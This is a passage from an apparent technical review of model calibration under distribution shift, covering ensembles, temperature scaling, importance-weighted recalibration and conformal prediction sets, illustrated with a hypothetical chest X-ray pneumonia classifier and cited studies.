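An ensemble that averages its members' probabilities cannot be more confident in its answer than the members are, on average, in theirs. If one of two models gives 90% to pneumonia and the other gives 90% to no pneumonia, the ensemble gives 50% to each. Averaging therefore brings confidence closer to accuracy when the members are overconfident, as the single networks in the distortion tests were. If the members are already well calibrated, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident.

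Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, tested networks trained on CIFAR-100, an image dataset with a hundred categories. Single networks were right on 70.8% of the test images and had an ECE of 0.098. Averaging them raised accuracy to 78.4% and lowered the ECE to 0.059. When they applied temperature scaling to each network before averaging, the networks' ECE fell to 0.021, but the ensemble's rose from 0.059 to 0.132. Averaging had raised accuracy while lowering confidence, so the ensemble of nearly calibrated networks was badly underconfident.

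Averaging can also worsen calibration on changed data. In another experiment, Rahaman and Thiery trained on only 1,000 images using mixup, which blends pairs of training images and tends to make networks underconfident. On images with added noise, the single networks had an ECE of 0.066 and the ensemble 0.151. Temperature scaling the ensemble's output reduced its ECE to 0.017. *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) also concludes, from theory and further experiments on CIFAR-100, that even an ensemble of calibrated members needs calibrating itself.

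In these experiments, averaging first and recalibrating afterwards worked better, but Roschewitz and colleagues found the opposite on shifted data. An ensemble's lower confidence could help there if the shift has made its members overconfident.

### Could one larger network do the same?

Whatever its effect on calibration, averaging gives a lower (better) Brier score than the members' average whenever the members disagree. For each case, the ensemble's score equals the members' average score minus the variance of their probabilities. If the patient given probabilities of 95%, 60% and 40% has pneumonia, the members' squared errors average 0.174. The ensemble's squared error is 0.35² = 0.122, which is lower by the variance of the three probabilities, 0.052. If the patient is healthy, both errors are larger (0.474 and 0.422), but the difference is the same.

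This guarantee compares an ensemble with its average member. A developer with enough computing power for five networks could instead train one larger network. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) examined whether an ensemble has any advantage over the larger network.

Abe and colleagues first examined the claim that members disagree more on unfamiliar data, which is the main reason to expect a warning from an ensemble. In thirteen ensembles of five networks, members did disagree more on shifted images, but the individual members were also more uncertain about them. Disagreement was almost the same on original and shifted images for which the members had the same average uncertainty. It therefore did not provide a separate sign of shift, and Abe and colleagues advise caution in using it to tell an ambiguous image from an unfamiliar one.

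Next, they compared an ensemble of four networks with one wider network. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on the original CIFAR-10 test images and 0.210 on a newer set that other researchers collected in the same way. The ensemble and the wider network improved over a single small network on largely the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on the original images and 0.76 on the newer ones.

Finally, they plotted performance on the original data against performance on shifted data for a large collection of single networks, including 137 trained on CIFAR-10. Networks that did well on the original data generally did well on the shifted data too. Ensembles followed the same trend, including those that combined different network designs, so their performance under shift was about what one would predict from their performance on the original data.

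These results seem to conflict with those of Ovadia and colleagues, who doubled the number of filters (the pattern detectors in an image network) and found no improvement in accuracy or calibration under medium or strong distortion. But a larger network isn't always better, and Abe and colleagues' argument concerns single networks that already perform as well as the ensemble. They acknowledge that such networks are not always straightforward to train, and they still consider ensembles a reliable way to improve performance on both original and shifted data.

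*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review of the field, still calls ensembles the "de facto gold standard", but notes that their advantage narrows once the members are properly calibrated. Whether an ensemble behaves like a better single network has little bearing on whether a hospital should use one if it is available, since the ensemble would be better than one of its members in any case. The question matters more for how much the hospital should expect, because an ensemble that behaves like a better single network will also have that network's blind spots.

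### A test on satellite images

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, August 2026) tested ensembles on satellite and aerial imagery under much harsher conditions. The study compared 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers for other programs to use. Eight were trained on satellite or aerial images, seven were trained on ordinary photographs, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. The researchers left the encoders unchanged and trained only a final layer on top of each, called a linear probe, to classify images from four datasets. Developers often use large pretrained encoders this way because it requires little data and computing.

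They then corrupted the test images in three ways, at five levels of severity each. Simulated cloud and shadow covered from about 20% of the image to all of it, sensor noise imitated a failing detector, and motion blur smeared the image over 3 to 21 pixels. The encoders averaged 84% accuracy on clean images, but only 34% at the third level of cloud and 15% at the fifth. Sensor noise lowered accuracy even more, while accuracy under blur was still 66% at the third level.

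Confidence fell much less than accuracy. Average ECE rose from 0.034 on clean images to 0.400 at the third level of cloud for the encoders trained on satellite images, and from 0.038 to 0.241 for those trained on photographs. Choosing the encoder with the best calibration on clean images would not have avoided the problem, because the encoders' calibration ranking on clean images had almost no relation to their ranking under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation).

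Temperature scaling was one of three repairs that Lehmann and colleagues tried on these classifiers. They fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset, since developers usually don't have corrupted images when they calibrate a model. Scaling did not improve calibration at the third level of cloud, where the ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph encoders.

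Each ensemble averaged the probabilities of five linear probes trained on the same encoder. At the third level of cloud, ECE fell for 11 of the 15 pretrained encoders. The largest reduction was 0.093, for an encoder that started at about 0.44. For the satellite encoders, ECE fell by about 0.04 on average, to about 0.36. The benefit was also unstable across cloud levels. For one satellite encoder, the ensemble reduced ECE by 0.026 at the third level but increased it by 0.027 at the fifth.

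This is a weak version of a deep ensemble, so the result does not show that five whole networks would have failed as badly. All five probes used the same encoder's output, so they all lacked whatever the encoder missed under the cloud. A linear probe also has, in effect, one best solution for a given set of training data, so different random starts lead to similar probes. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommended random resamples of the data for models like this, and random starts for networks that can reach many different solutions. The researchers also trained the ensemble's probes differently from the single probe, which may account for some of the change in ECE.

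The encoders' behaviour suggests why sharing one encoder is a problem. When clouds, noise or blur changed the images, the satellite encoders' outputs changed less than those of the photograph encoders. If an encoder's output for a cloudy image is much like its output for a clear one, every probe that uses it will tend to be about as confident on both. Encoders whose outputs changed less also tended to have larger increases in ECE, but this is only a correlation, and the encoders differed in size and design as well as in training data. One satellite encoder's outputs changed little, yet it was the least overconfident of all the encoders.

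The remaining repair replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that averages over many possible functions from inputs to answers and is less certain where those functions differ. Under heavy cloud, it roughly halved the signed error (average confidence minus average accuracy) at similar accuracy. On clean images, however, its ECE was about 0.108, compared with 0.036 for the linear probe. It also took more computation to train, and the researchers had to change its settings before it gave stable results.

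The study used synthetic corruptions, and complete cloud cover changes an image more than a new X-ray scanner is likely to. The study is therefore better evidence that these repairs can fail than of how often they will.

### What an ensemble costs and which gaps it narrows

Five networks need five training runs, five times the storage and five calculations for every image. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that going beyond ten members brings little further improvement. Ovadia and colleagues found that five members provided most of the benefit, although larger ensembles, up to 50 networks, still helped a little. Temperature scaling needs almost no computation or storage beyond that of a single network. A hospital can probably manage the extra calculations per X-ray. They are harder to manage for very large models, which may be why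 developers share one encoder among several probes, although this gives up much of the variety that makes an ensemble useful.

An ensemble mainly narrows one of the three gaps between the screen and the best decision, the gap in the level of confidence, and only when its members are overconfident. It can also narrow the gap in discrimination. If the members agreed on the half of the images that the model handles well and disagreed on the other half, the averaged score would be lower for the weak half, and the radiologist would know when to decide alone. In the image tests of Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles' high-confidence answers were right more often than those of a single network. But if the weak half consists of patients with chest drains and every member relies on the drain, the scores stay high in both halves and the gap in discrimination remains. The gap in private knowledge also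 remains, because no member has the patient's history.

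## Readjusting confidence for the new data

Averaging several networks lowers confidence by an amount that depends on how much the networks disagree, which may not match the drop in accuracy. Recalibration instead sets the amount by comparing the model's confidence scores with known answers. It changes only the scores the program displays, not the network, so a hospital could recalibrate a program that someone else built. How well this works depends mostly on whether the hospital has images from its own patients with confirmed diagnoses, images without diagnoses, or no images yet.

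### Temperature scaling

A network first computes a raw score for each possible answer and then converts the raw scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides every raw score by the same number, the temperature T, before the conversion. If z_k is the raw score of answer k, its probability becomes

p_k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(z_j ÷ T)

With two possible answers, the model's confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−z ÷ T)), where z is the gap between their raw scores and T is the temperature. A temperature of 1 leaves the scores unchanged, so a gap of 2.2 gives 90% confidence. A temperature of 2 halves the gap to 1.1, which lowers the confidence to 75%.

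| Raw score gap | Confidence at T = 1 | At T = 2 | At T = 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.4 | 99% | 90% | 69% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 60% |
| 1.1 | 75% | 63% | 55% |

Developers choose the T that gives the lowest log loss on labelled cases the network did not train on. Log loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer). Suppose the gap is 2.2 on every image and the model is right on 60% of them. The log loss is 0.99 at T = 1 and 0.73 at T = 2, and it reaches its minimum of 0.67 at T = 5.4, where the confidence is 60%.

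Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed the method as a simpler version of Platt scaling, which replaces z with a × z + b and fits both a and b. They had found that a 110-layer network was much more confident than accurate, while a five-layer network of 1990s design was not. Part of their explanation is that once a large network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce its training loss only by becoming more confident. Fitting a single number worked well on most of their image and document datasets, but they assumed that the labelled cases and the later cases came from the same distribution.

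Each row of the table keeps its place at every temperature, because dividing by a positive number does not change the order of the gaps. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, give the general rule that any strictly increasing adjustment of a score leaves its AUC exactly as it was, on source and target data alike. So temperature scaling can correct the level of confidence, but a radiologist who checks the least confident answers first would check the same images in the same order. (With more than two possible answers, the order of cases can change somewhat, but the model's answer to each case does not.)

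Most of the problem at the invented second hospital was that the model's confidence was too high overall. A temperature of 5.4 lowers the scores of 90%, 70% and 60% to 60%, 54% and 52%, close to the actual accuracies, and reduces the ECE from 0.205 to about 0.006.

Temperature scaling cannot correct a label shift, because it only moves scores towards 50% or away from it. In the earlier comparison of Mount Sinai and the NIH, where pneumonia was much rarer at the NIH, the right correction lowered a score of 90% to 17%. Platt scaling can do this with a = 1 and b = −3.76, the logarithm of the factor by which the odds of pneumonia changed.

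### With diagnoses from the new hospital

Suppose the second hospital confirms the diagnosis for 100 of its own images and finds that the model is right on 60. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 100) = 0.049. A 95% range extends about two standard errors either way, so the true accuracy could be from about 50% to 70%. For images with a raw score gap of 2.2, an accuracy of 70% requires a temperature of 2.6, and an accuracy of 50% requires an infinite temperature.

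Even this rough estimate may be good enough, because the radiologist who is right on 75% of the images without the model should decide alone wherever in that range the true value falls. Halving the margin takes 400 images. Adjusting each group of scores separately takes many more, since 25 images give a group's accuracy only to within about 20 points. Temperature scaling uses all the labels to fit one number, so it is a natural choice when labels are few.

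Afrin and Shihab tested how well recalibration works with very few labels. They studied language models acting as judges, which estimate the probability that another model's answer is correct. The tests covered thirteen judges and eight kinds of task, such as maths problems and reading comprehension. When they fitted Platt scaling to one kind of task and applied it to another, recalibration did harm at a rate of 0.34. When they fitted a temperature to only 16 labelled cases from the new task, the rate was 0.09.

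This is better than one would expect, because 16 cases are only enough to estimate an accuracy of 60% to within about 24 percentage points. However, the judges' raw scores were very poor. Their average Brier score in the main tests was 0.414, while a judge that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25. Almost any reduction in confidence would have improved such scores, so a model that starts out better would probably gain less from 16 labels.

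Afrin and Shihab found that a fall in accuracy is a weak test of whether a model needs recalibrating. Suppose a judge gives half of the answers a 25% chance of being correct and the other half 75%. If 25% of the first half and 75% of the second half are correct, the scores are perfect. If those shares are reversed, every score is off by 50 points, but 50% of the answers are correct overall in both cases. In Afrin and Shihab's tests, the correlation between the change in accuracy and the failure of recalibration was 0.25, with a range that included zero. It fell to 0.09 when the answers came from a different model. A hospital would therefore do better to use its labels to recalibrate than to check first whether accuracy has fallen.

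### With images but no diagnoses

Diagnoses are expensive, but the second hospital will soon have plenty of undiagnosed images. Importance weighting uses these images to work out which of the first hospital's labelled images should count most. It assumes a covariate shift, which means that a given image has the same probability of pneumonia at both hospitals.

In the earlier example of a covariate shift, answers given at 90% confidence were right for 96% of sharp images and 56% of grainy ones, and the share of sharp images fell from 85% at the first hospital to 10% at the second. Each image's weight is the frequency of such images in the target data divided by their frequency in the source data:

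w(x) = P_target(x) ÷ P_source(x)

A sharp image gets a weight of 0.10 ÷ 0.85 = 0.12, and a grainy one gets 0.90 ÷ 0.15 = 6. Among 100 labelled images from the first hospital, the 85 sharp ones count as 10 and the 15 grainy ones count as 90. The weighted accuracy is 0.10 × 96% + 0.90 × 56% = 60%, which is the accuracy at the second hospital. Fitting a temperature to the weighted images gives 5.4, without any diagnoses from the second hospital.

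Real images can't simply be sorted into two kinds and counted, so Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, trained another classifier to guess which dataset an image came from. If that classifier is trained on equal numbers of images from both datasets and gives an image a probability g of coming from the source, the image's weight is (1 − g) ÷ g. For a grainy image, g would be 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.90) = 0.143, which gives a weight of 6 again. Park and colleagues then fitted the temperature to the weighted source images.

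Pampari and Ermon proved that the weighted loss on the source data equals the loss on the target data if the shift is a covariate shift and every kind of target image also occurs in the source. In their small artificial example, where they knew the exact weights, weighted recalibration came close to recalibration on target labels.

The weights also make the labels less informative. In the hospital example, 15 grainy images carry 90% of the total weight. By a standard formula for the effective number of cases, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², the 100 labelled images provide about as much precision as 18 equally weighted ones. If the new scanners produced images unlike any at the first hospital, the weights would be infinite and the method would have no relevant labelled images to use.

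These weaknesses showed up when Park and colleagues tested the method on images of digits from three collections (MNIST, USPS and photographs of house numbers) and on photographs of office objects. They also tried training an extra layer to produce similar outputs for source and target images, which keeps the weights from growing too large. The table gives the ECE on the target data.

| Source → target | No recalibration | Temperature scaling on source data | Weighted temperature scaling | Weights and additional layer |
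|---|---|---|---|---|
| USPS → MNIST | 0.424 | 0.369 | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| MNIST → USPS | 0.213 | 0.122 | 0.159 | 0.109 |
| MNIST → house numbers | 0.600 | 0.103 | 0.255 | 0.086 |
| Camera photographs → Amazon photographs | 0.351 | 0.662 | 0.659 | 0.213 |

Weights alone removed most of the error in the first row but did worse than ordinary temperature scaling in the next two. In the last row, ordinary temperature scaling nearly doubled the error. The camera collection had only 74 images for the fit, and the network may have been right on nearly all of them, in which case the best temperature would have raised its confidence. For the move to house numbers, the ECE with weights alone had a standard deviation of 0.09 across runs, which Park and colleagues attribute to large differences in the estimated weights.

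Wang, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation*, tried to limit the extreme weights by raising every weight to a power λ between 0 and 1. They searched for the λ and T that together gave the lowest weighted ECE. With λ = 0.5, the weights in the hospital example change from 6 and 0.12 to about 2.4 and 0.34. The effective number of cases rises from 18 to 43, but the weighted accuracy becomes 74% instead of 60%. That change would be a mistake if the original weights were exact, but estimated weights contain errors, and shrinking the largest ones limits the damage.

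They tested this on Office-Home, a collection of pictures of 65 kinds of objects in four styles, such as clipart and product photographs. The average ECE was 0.227 without recalibration, 0.175 with ordinary temperature scaling, 0.180 with the method of Park and colleagues, and 0.116 with their own. A temperature fitted on target labels reached 0.061, so their method achieved about two thirds of the reduction possible with those labels. The results varied widely, however. Between clipart and art, their method was no better than ordinary temperature scaling (0.218 for both), while target labels would have reduced the ECE to 0.070.

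### Why no method can guarantee calibration without labels

Importance weighting gives the right answer only for a covariate shift, and it is impossible to tell from the second hospital's images whether one occurred. Suppose half of the patients at the first hospital have pneumonia, and a shadow is visible in 90% of those with pneumonia and 10% of the others. Then 90% of the patients with a shadow have pneumonia. At the second hospital, only 18% of the images show a shadow.

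If this is a covariate shift, a shadow still means pneumonia 90% of the time. If it is a label shift, pneumonia looks the same as before but is rarer. A pneumonia rate of 10% would explain why 18% of the images show a shadow, because 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. In that case, half of the patients with shadows are healthy, and the right confidence is 50%. The hospital's images and the first hospital's records are the same in both cases, so the hospital can't tell from them which confidence is right.

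Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, use a similar example with two overlapping bell curves. They prove that knowing the source data and the target inputs completely is not enough to determine a classifier's accuracy on the target data, unless some assumption about the shift also determines P(Y|X) there. No single method can therefore work for every kind of shift. They credit Ben-David and colleagues (2010), among others, with the related result that finding the best classifier for the target data from this information also requires further assumptions.

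The result about accuracy also applies to calibration. Calibrated confidence scores average to the model's accuracy, so a method that always produced calibrated scores would also always give the accuracy, which is impossible.

Afrin and Shihab prove that for some pairs of targets that look identical without labels, every method that uses no labels has a calibration error of at least 0.25 on one of the two. For example, suppose two hospitals have the same kind of images but define pneumonia differently. The model might be right on 90% of the images at one and 40% at the other. A method without labels has the same information at both, so it must show the same score. If it shows 65%, it is off by 25 points at both hospitals, and any other score is further off at one of them.

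Assuming a particular kind of shift can restore a guarantee. For a covariate shift in which every target image has a counterpart in the source, one can weight the labelled cases by image, as above. For a label shift, one can weight them by diagnosis, after estimating the new frequency of each diagnosis from the model's outputs, as in the calculation that gave 10%. Both guarantees require accurate weights, and even then a single temperature may not remove all of the calibration error. If weighted recalibration fails, the failure alone does not show why. Afrin and Shihab point out that the relation between input and answer may have changed, some target inputs may have no counterpart in the source, the estimated weights may be wrong, or there may be too few cases.

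Other methods make assumptions that are harder to state. Garg and colleagues estimate accuracy by choosing a confidence threshold on the source data so that the share of cases above it equals the accuracy. If the model is right on 90% of the source images and 90% of them have a confidence above 0.62, the threshold is 0.62. If only 70% of the target images exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 70%. In tests on many image and text datasets, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. But at a hospital where the model still reports 90% confidence for image after image, the estimate would stay the same however many answers were wrong. *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026) derives a correction for networks that classify the nodes of a graph. The correction needs no target labels, but it uses an accuracy estimate of this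 kind and is only as reliable as that estimate.

*CyberCane* (2026) reports a practical test on e-mail filters. The researchers assumed that a phishing detector's scores for unlabelled mail form two groups, treated the lower-scoring group as legitimate, and set the detector's threshold to flag at most 1% of that group. This largely worked on some older mail collections, where the best conventional detectors flagged between 0.2% and 3.4% of legitimate messages. On a newer collection, they flagged between 5% and 10%. An organisation could not have predicted from the unlabelled mail which result it would get.

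### With no data from the new hospital

A manufacturer may have to set the confidence before it knows where its program will run, and calibrating carefully on source data is not enough. Dong and colleagues calibrated digit classifiers to an ECE of 0.015 on source data, but the ECE on another collection of digits was 0.162. In the earlier tests on distorted photographs and satellite images, a temperature fitted on clean images also helped only partly or not at all.

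One option is to alter the labelled source images at random before fitting the temperature, as Tomani and colleagues did in a 2021 study. The model makes more mistakes on altered images, so the fitted temperature is higher and the confidence lower. Roschewitz and colleagues object that this works only to the extent that the alterations resemble the real shift.

Another option is to add images unrelated to the task, such as photographs of textured surfaces for an X-ray classifier. No answer is right for these images, so developers label each one with the same probability for every possible answer (50% each if there are two). They then fit the temperature to the labelled source images and the unrelated images together.

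Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on 1,000 source images with a raw score gap of 2.2, and 100 unrelated images have the same gap. The best temperature is about 1.2, which lowers the confidence on the source images from 90% to 86%. If the model is more certain about the unrelated images, with a gap of 4.4, the best temperature is about 1.5 and the confidence falls to 81%. In either case the model becomes slightly underconfident at the first hospital and less overconfident at the second. The unrelated images contain no information about the size of the shift, so the method in effect lowers confidence generally.

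A third option is to change how the model is trained. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification*, blur the fine detail in some training images so that the network relies less on patterns that may not recur elsewhere. Because losing this detail can worsen calibration on the source data, they correct any training step that would worsen it. They report better calibration under several kinds of shift without worsening it on the source data.

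### Eight tasks with real shifts

Most tests of these methods use artificial distortions or small collections of digits and objects. Roschewitz and colleagues compared them on eight image classification tasks with real shifts, training 420 models in total. Four tasks were medical:

- chest X-rays from another hospital system
- mammograms from other scanners
- photographs of the retina from other countries and cameras
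- tissue slides that other hospitals had stained differently

The other four used ordinary pictures, with changes such as wildlife photographs from new locations, or drawings and clipart in place of photographs. The researchers trained six network designs from scratch and fine-tuned several large pretrained networks, known as foundation models, for each task.

Adding unrelated images to the calibration set improved calibration on the shifted data in all eight tasks. The added images came from the same collection of texture photographs each time and amounted to about 10% of the calibration set. The textures helped even for medical images, which look nothing like them.

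Temperature scaling with these images was at least as good as energy-based scaling, a more complex method designed for shifted data that computes a separate temperature for each image. Energy-based scaling normally uses unrelated images too. When every method had access to them, the researchers found no significant differences between methods, so the advantage of energy-based scaling seems to have come from the extra images. Another specialised method adjusts the temperature according to how far an image is from familiar ones. It helped considerably with mammograms, changed little for chest X-rays, and sometimes worsened calibration for tissue slides.

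In five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, methods that did better on the shifted data tended to do worse on the source data, sometimes much worse with the unrelated images. A hospital whose patients and scanners resemble the original ones would then get a less accurate score, with no need for the protection against shifted data.

Fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, on both source and shifted data. This was due to pretraining, not model size, since larger models trained from scratch tended to be worse calibrated. Changing the training loss to discourage high confidence also improved the raw confidence scores on shifted data, but it made no consistent difference once the researchers recalibrated the models.

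They also built ensembles of three models each. With every recalibration method they used, the ensembles were better calibrated on shifted data than their members were on average. Recalibrating each member before averaging gave lower errors on the shifted data, while recalibrating the average gave lower errors on the source data in most tasks. This helps explain why Rahaman and Thiery, who worked mainly with unshifted data, preferred to recalibrate last.

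Unrelated images often made the ensembles worse on both shifted and source data, perhaps because averaging had already lowered the ensembles' confidence and the images lowered it further. The best results overall came from ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature scaling applied to each member before averaging.

The study covers only image classification and measures average calibration, not how well the scores pick out wrong answers. The Brier score, which also rewards discrimination, improved with ensembles and foundation models, but both change the predictions themselves. Temperature scaling leaves the predictions unchanged, whether or not unrelated images are used.

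### Repeating the repair after deployment

The data may shift more than once while a model is in use for years, so one recalibration may not last. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes a recalibration schedule for a model that predicts loan defaults, trained on loans issued before 2010. In each period, the lender uses the previous period's outcomes to fit a new stepwise curve that never falls and maps old scores to new ones (isotonic regression). The alternatives are to leave the model alone or to retrain it every period, and the study counts retraining as much more expensive.

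Such a schedule assumes that the next period will resemble the last one. *VX-One* (2026) describes a case where this assumption failed, in a system for triage at a security perimeter. Adjustments fitted on past data worked on a day that resembled that data, but after a sharp change on the second day, they barely reduced the ECE of the system's first-stage filter, from 0.553 to 0.549. Methods that assume a label shift also failed, estimating that at most 4% of the second day's cases belonged to the category in question when the true share was 55.5%.

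An adjustment fitted on labels from the changed data cut the ECE of another of the system's outputs from 0.543 to 0.056, although nobody would have had those labels in time. The study concludes that recalibrating the filter in every period is a partial fix that takes few resources, and that the filter's discrimination limits what any such adjustment can achieve.

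## Giving a set of possible answers: conformal prediction under covariate shift

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers, whereas recalibration only changes the confidence number beside a single answer. The radiologist might see "pneumonia or fluid" instead of "pneumonia, 55%". Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators developed the method in the early 2000s. The coverage of such sets is the share of cases in which they contain the right answer. The method mathematically guarantees that coverage will reach the chosen rate for any model, however badly calibrated, but the guarantee depends on a condition that a distribution shift breaks.

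### Building a set

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and some labelled cases the model did not train on, called calibration cases. Each calibration case gets a score that is high when the model did badly on it. The simplest score is one minus the probability the model gave to the right answer, so if the model gave the right answer 30%, the case scores 0.7.

The developer then chooses an error allowance α, such as 20%, and sorts the n scores from low to high. The threshold is the score at position (n + 1) × (1 − α), with the position rounded up. For a new case, the program calculates the score each possible answer would have if it were right. Every answer with a score at or below the threshold goes into the set.

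Suppose nine calibration cases have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and the error allowance is 20%. The threshold is the eighth-lowest score, 0.8, because 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. If the model gives a new image 55% for pneumonia, 25% for fluid, 15% for a collapsed lung and 5% for no finding, the set is pneumonia and fluid. If it gave pneumonia 97%, the set would contain only pneumonia, so the size of a set shows how unsure the model is.

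If there are only two possible answers, such as pneumonia and no pneumonia, a set containing both rules nothing out, so it is in effect no answer.

### What the guarantee means

The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning they were equally likely to arrive in any order. Ten X-rays picked at random from one hospital's patients are exchangeable, but nine from an old scanner followed by one from a new scanner are not, because the new scanner's image always comes last.

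*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains the guarantee by ranking the scores. If the nine calibration scores and the new case's score are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 10 among the ten scores. It has an 8 in 10 chance of being one of the eight smallest, in which case it cannot exceed the threshold, which is the eighth smallest calibration score. The set therefore contains the right answer at least 80% of the time.

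The coverage guarantee does not depend on the quality of the model, but a poor model produces larger sets. The calibration cases need not resemble the model's training data, so a hospital with enough confirmed diagnoses could calibrate the sets from a program built elsewhere on its own patients and have the guarantee.

The 80% is an average over cases, and coverage can differ greatly between kinds of cases. In *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025) built sets with 90% coverage for photographs of 1,081 plant species. The sets contained only 1.57 names on average, but for 421 species they included the right name less than half the time, which higher coverage of common species offset in the average. When Ding and colleagues required 90% coverage for each species separately, the average set grew to 780 names, because many rare species had too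 few calibration images to set a useful threshold. They got a better compromise by dividing the model's probability for each species by how common the species is. The average set then had 2.57 names, and the number of species with coverage below one half fell to 180.

The 80% is also an average over the different sets of calibration cases the developer might have collected. With nine calibration cases, the coverage a hospital actually gets has a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points around 80%, compared with about 1.3 points with 999 cases. Hullman and colleagues point out that some applied papers nevertheless describe conformal sets as individual measures of uncertainty, as if each patient's set had the stated chance of containing the correct answer.

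### Weighting the calibration cases

Covariate shift breaks coverage for the same reason it breaks calibration. If the sets miss the right answer more often for grainy images than for sharp ones, coverage falls at a hospital with more grainy images, although the screen still shows the old rate.

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019), Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee with the same importance weights that serve to recalibrate scores. The new image needs a weight too, because its true score is unknown and might be higher than any calibration score. The threshold is the smallest calibration score q for which

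(weight of the calibration cases with scores up to q) ÷ (weight of all calibration cases + weight of the new case) ≥ 1 − α

If every weight is 1, the formula gives the ordinary threshold. Here it is for the nine scores and the 20% allowance.

| Weights | Total weight | Share with scores up to 0.8 | Share with scores up to 0.9 | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for every case | 10 | 80% | 90% | 0.8 |
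| 3 for the three highest scores and the new case, 1 for the rest | 18 | 67% | 83% | 0.9 |
| The same, but 6 for the new case | 21 | 57% | 71% | None |

The weights of 3 mean that images like the ones the model handled worst are three times as common at the new hospital. The threshold rises to 0.9, so an answer needs a probability of only 10% to enter the set, and collapsed lung joins pneumonia and fluid. When the new image has a weight of 6, the nine calibration cases together make up less than 80% of the total weight, so no finite threshold exists and the set contains every answer. The calibration cases include too few images like this one to rule anything out. With these nine cases, the largest weight that still gives a finite threshold is 3.75, at which the new image makes up 20% of the total.

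This limit matters in practice, because shifted images tend to have large weights. In the earlier example of 100 labelled images from the first hospital, each grainy image had a weight of 6 and the total weight was 100. A new grainy image makes up 6 ÷ 106 = 5.7% of the total, so sets with 90% coverage can leave out some answers. For 95% coverage, every grainy image would get a set with all the answers until the hospital had about 114 labelled images. Like weighted recalibration, weighted sets also require every kind of target image to be possible in the source data, a condition that *JAWS* (2022) states formally.

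Sets with correct coverage may still not be useful, because they cannot separate strong cases from weak ones if the model's scores do not. The invented pneumonia model gives 90% confidence to every image. At the first hospital it is right on 90% of images, so nine in ten calibration scores are 0.1, and with a 20% allowance each set contains only the model's answer. At the second hospital, coverage drops to 60%. With the right weights, 60% of the weight is at a score of 0.1 and 40% at 0.9, so the threshold becomes 0.9 and every set contains both "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The radiologist would then decide alone and be right on 75% of the images, the same as with a recalibrated score of 60%.

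### Estimated weights and other kinds of shift

The second hospital has to estimate the weights from its undiagnosed images. Tibshirani and colleagues found that estimated weights could still give correct coverage in an example with few input variables. But an X-ray has a great many pixels, and in *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022), Barber and colleagues stress that coverage is right only if the ratio is known exactly or approximated well.

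Suppose the estimates put the share of grainy images at 50% instead of the true 90%, and the resulting threshold covers 98% of sharp images and 82% of grainy ones. The hospital would calculate a coverage of 90%, as intended, but the real coverage would be about 84% (0.10 × 98% + 0.90 × 82%), and nothing on the screen would show the difference.

Under label shift, one has to weight the calibration cases by diagnosis instead of by image, as in recalibration. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) credits this version to Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021). The new patient's diagnosis is unknown, so the program tries each possible answer with that answer's weight.

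Guaranteeing coverage separately for each condition, as Ding and colleagues tried for plants, also protects against a label shift and needs no weights. If 90% of pneumonia patients and 90% of healthy patients get a set that contains the right answer, overall coverage is 90% however many patients have pneumonia. With two common conditions the sets may grow only a little, but with a thousand plant species the result was a list of 780 names. None of these corrections works for a concept shift, in which the right answers change, and no correction could without labels or assumptions.

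Ordinary covariate shift also assumes that the new inputs do not depend on the training data. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) discusses the case where they do, known as feedback covariate shift. It could arise if a hospital used the model's predictions to choose which patients to X-ray next. In principle, weighting can work for any data distribution if each order in which the cases could have arrived is given a weight. Barber and Tibshirani have since extended this to training methods whose result depends on the order of the data. But to calculate the weights, a hospital would need to know how probable each order is, which it rarely would.

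### Guarantees for an unknown shift

Barber and colleagues take a different approach to the weights. They choose them in advance without estimating anything, for example by giving recent cases more weight than old ones, and then calculate how much coverage could be lost. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) gives their bound in this form:

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ × dᵢ

Here w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration case i divided by the total weight, with the new case counted as 1. The distance dᵢ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the distribution of the data would change if case i and the new case swapped places. If the cases are exchangeable, every dᵢ is 0 and the coverage guarantee is not weakened, whatever the weights.

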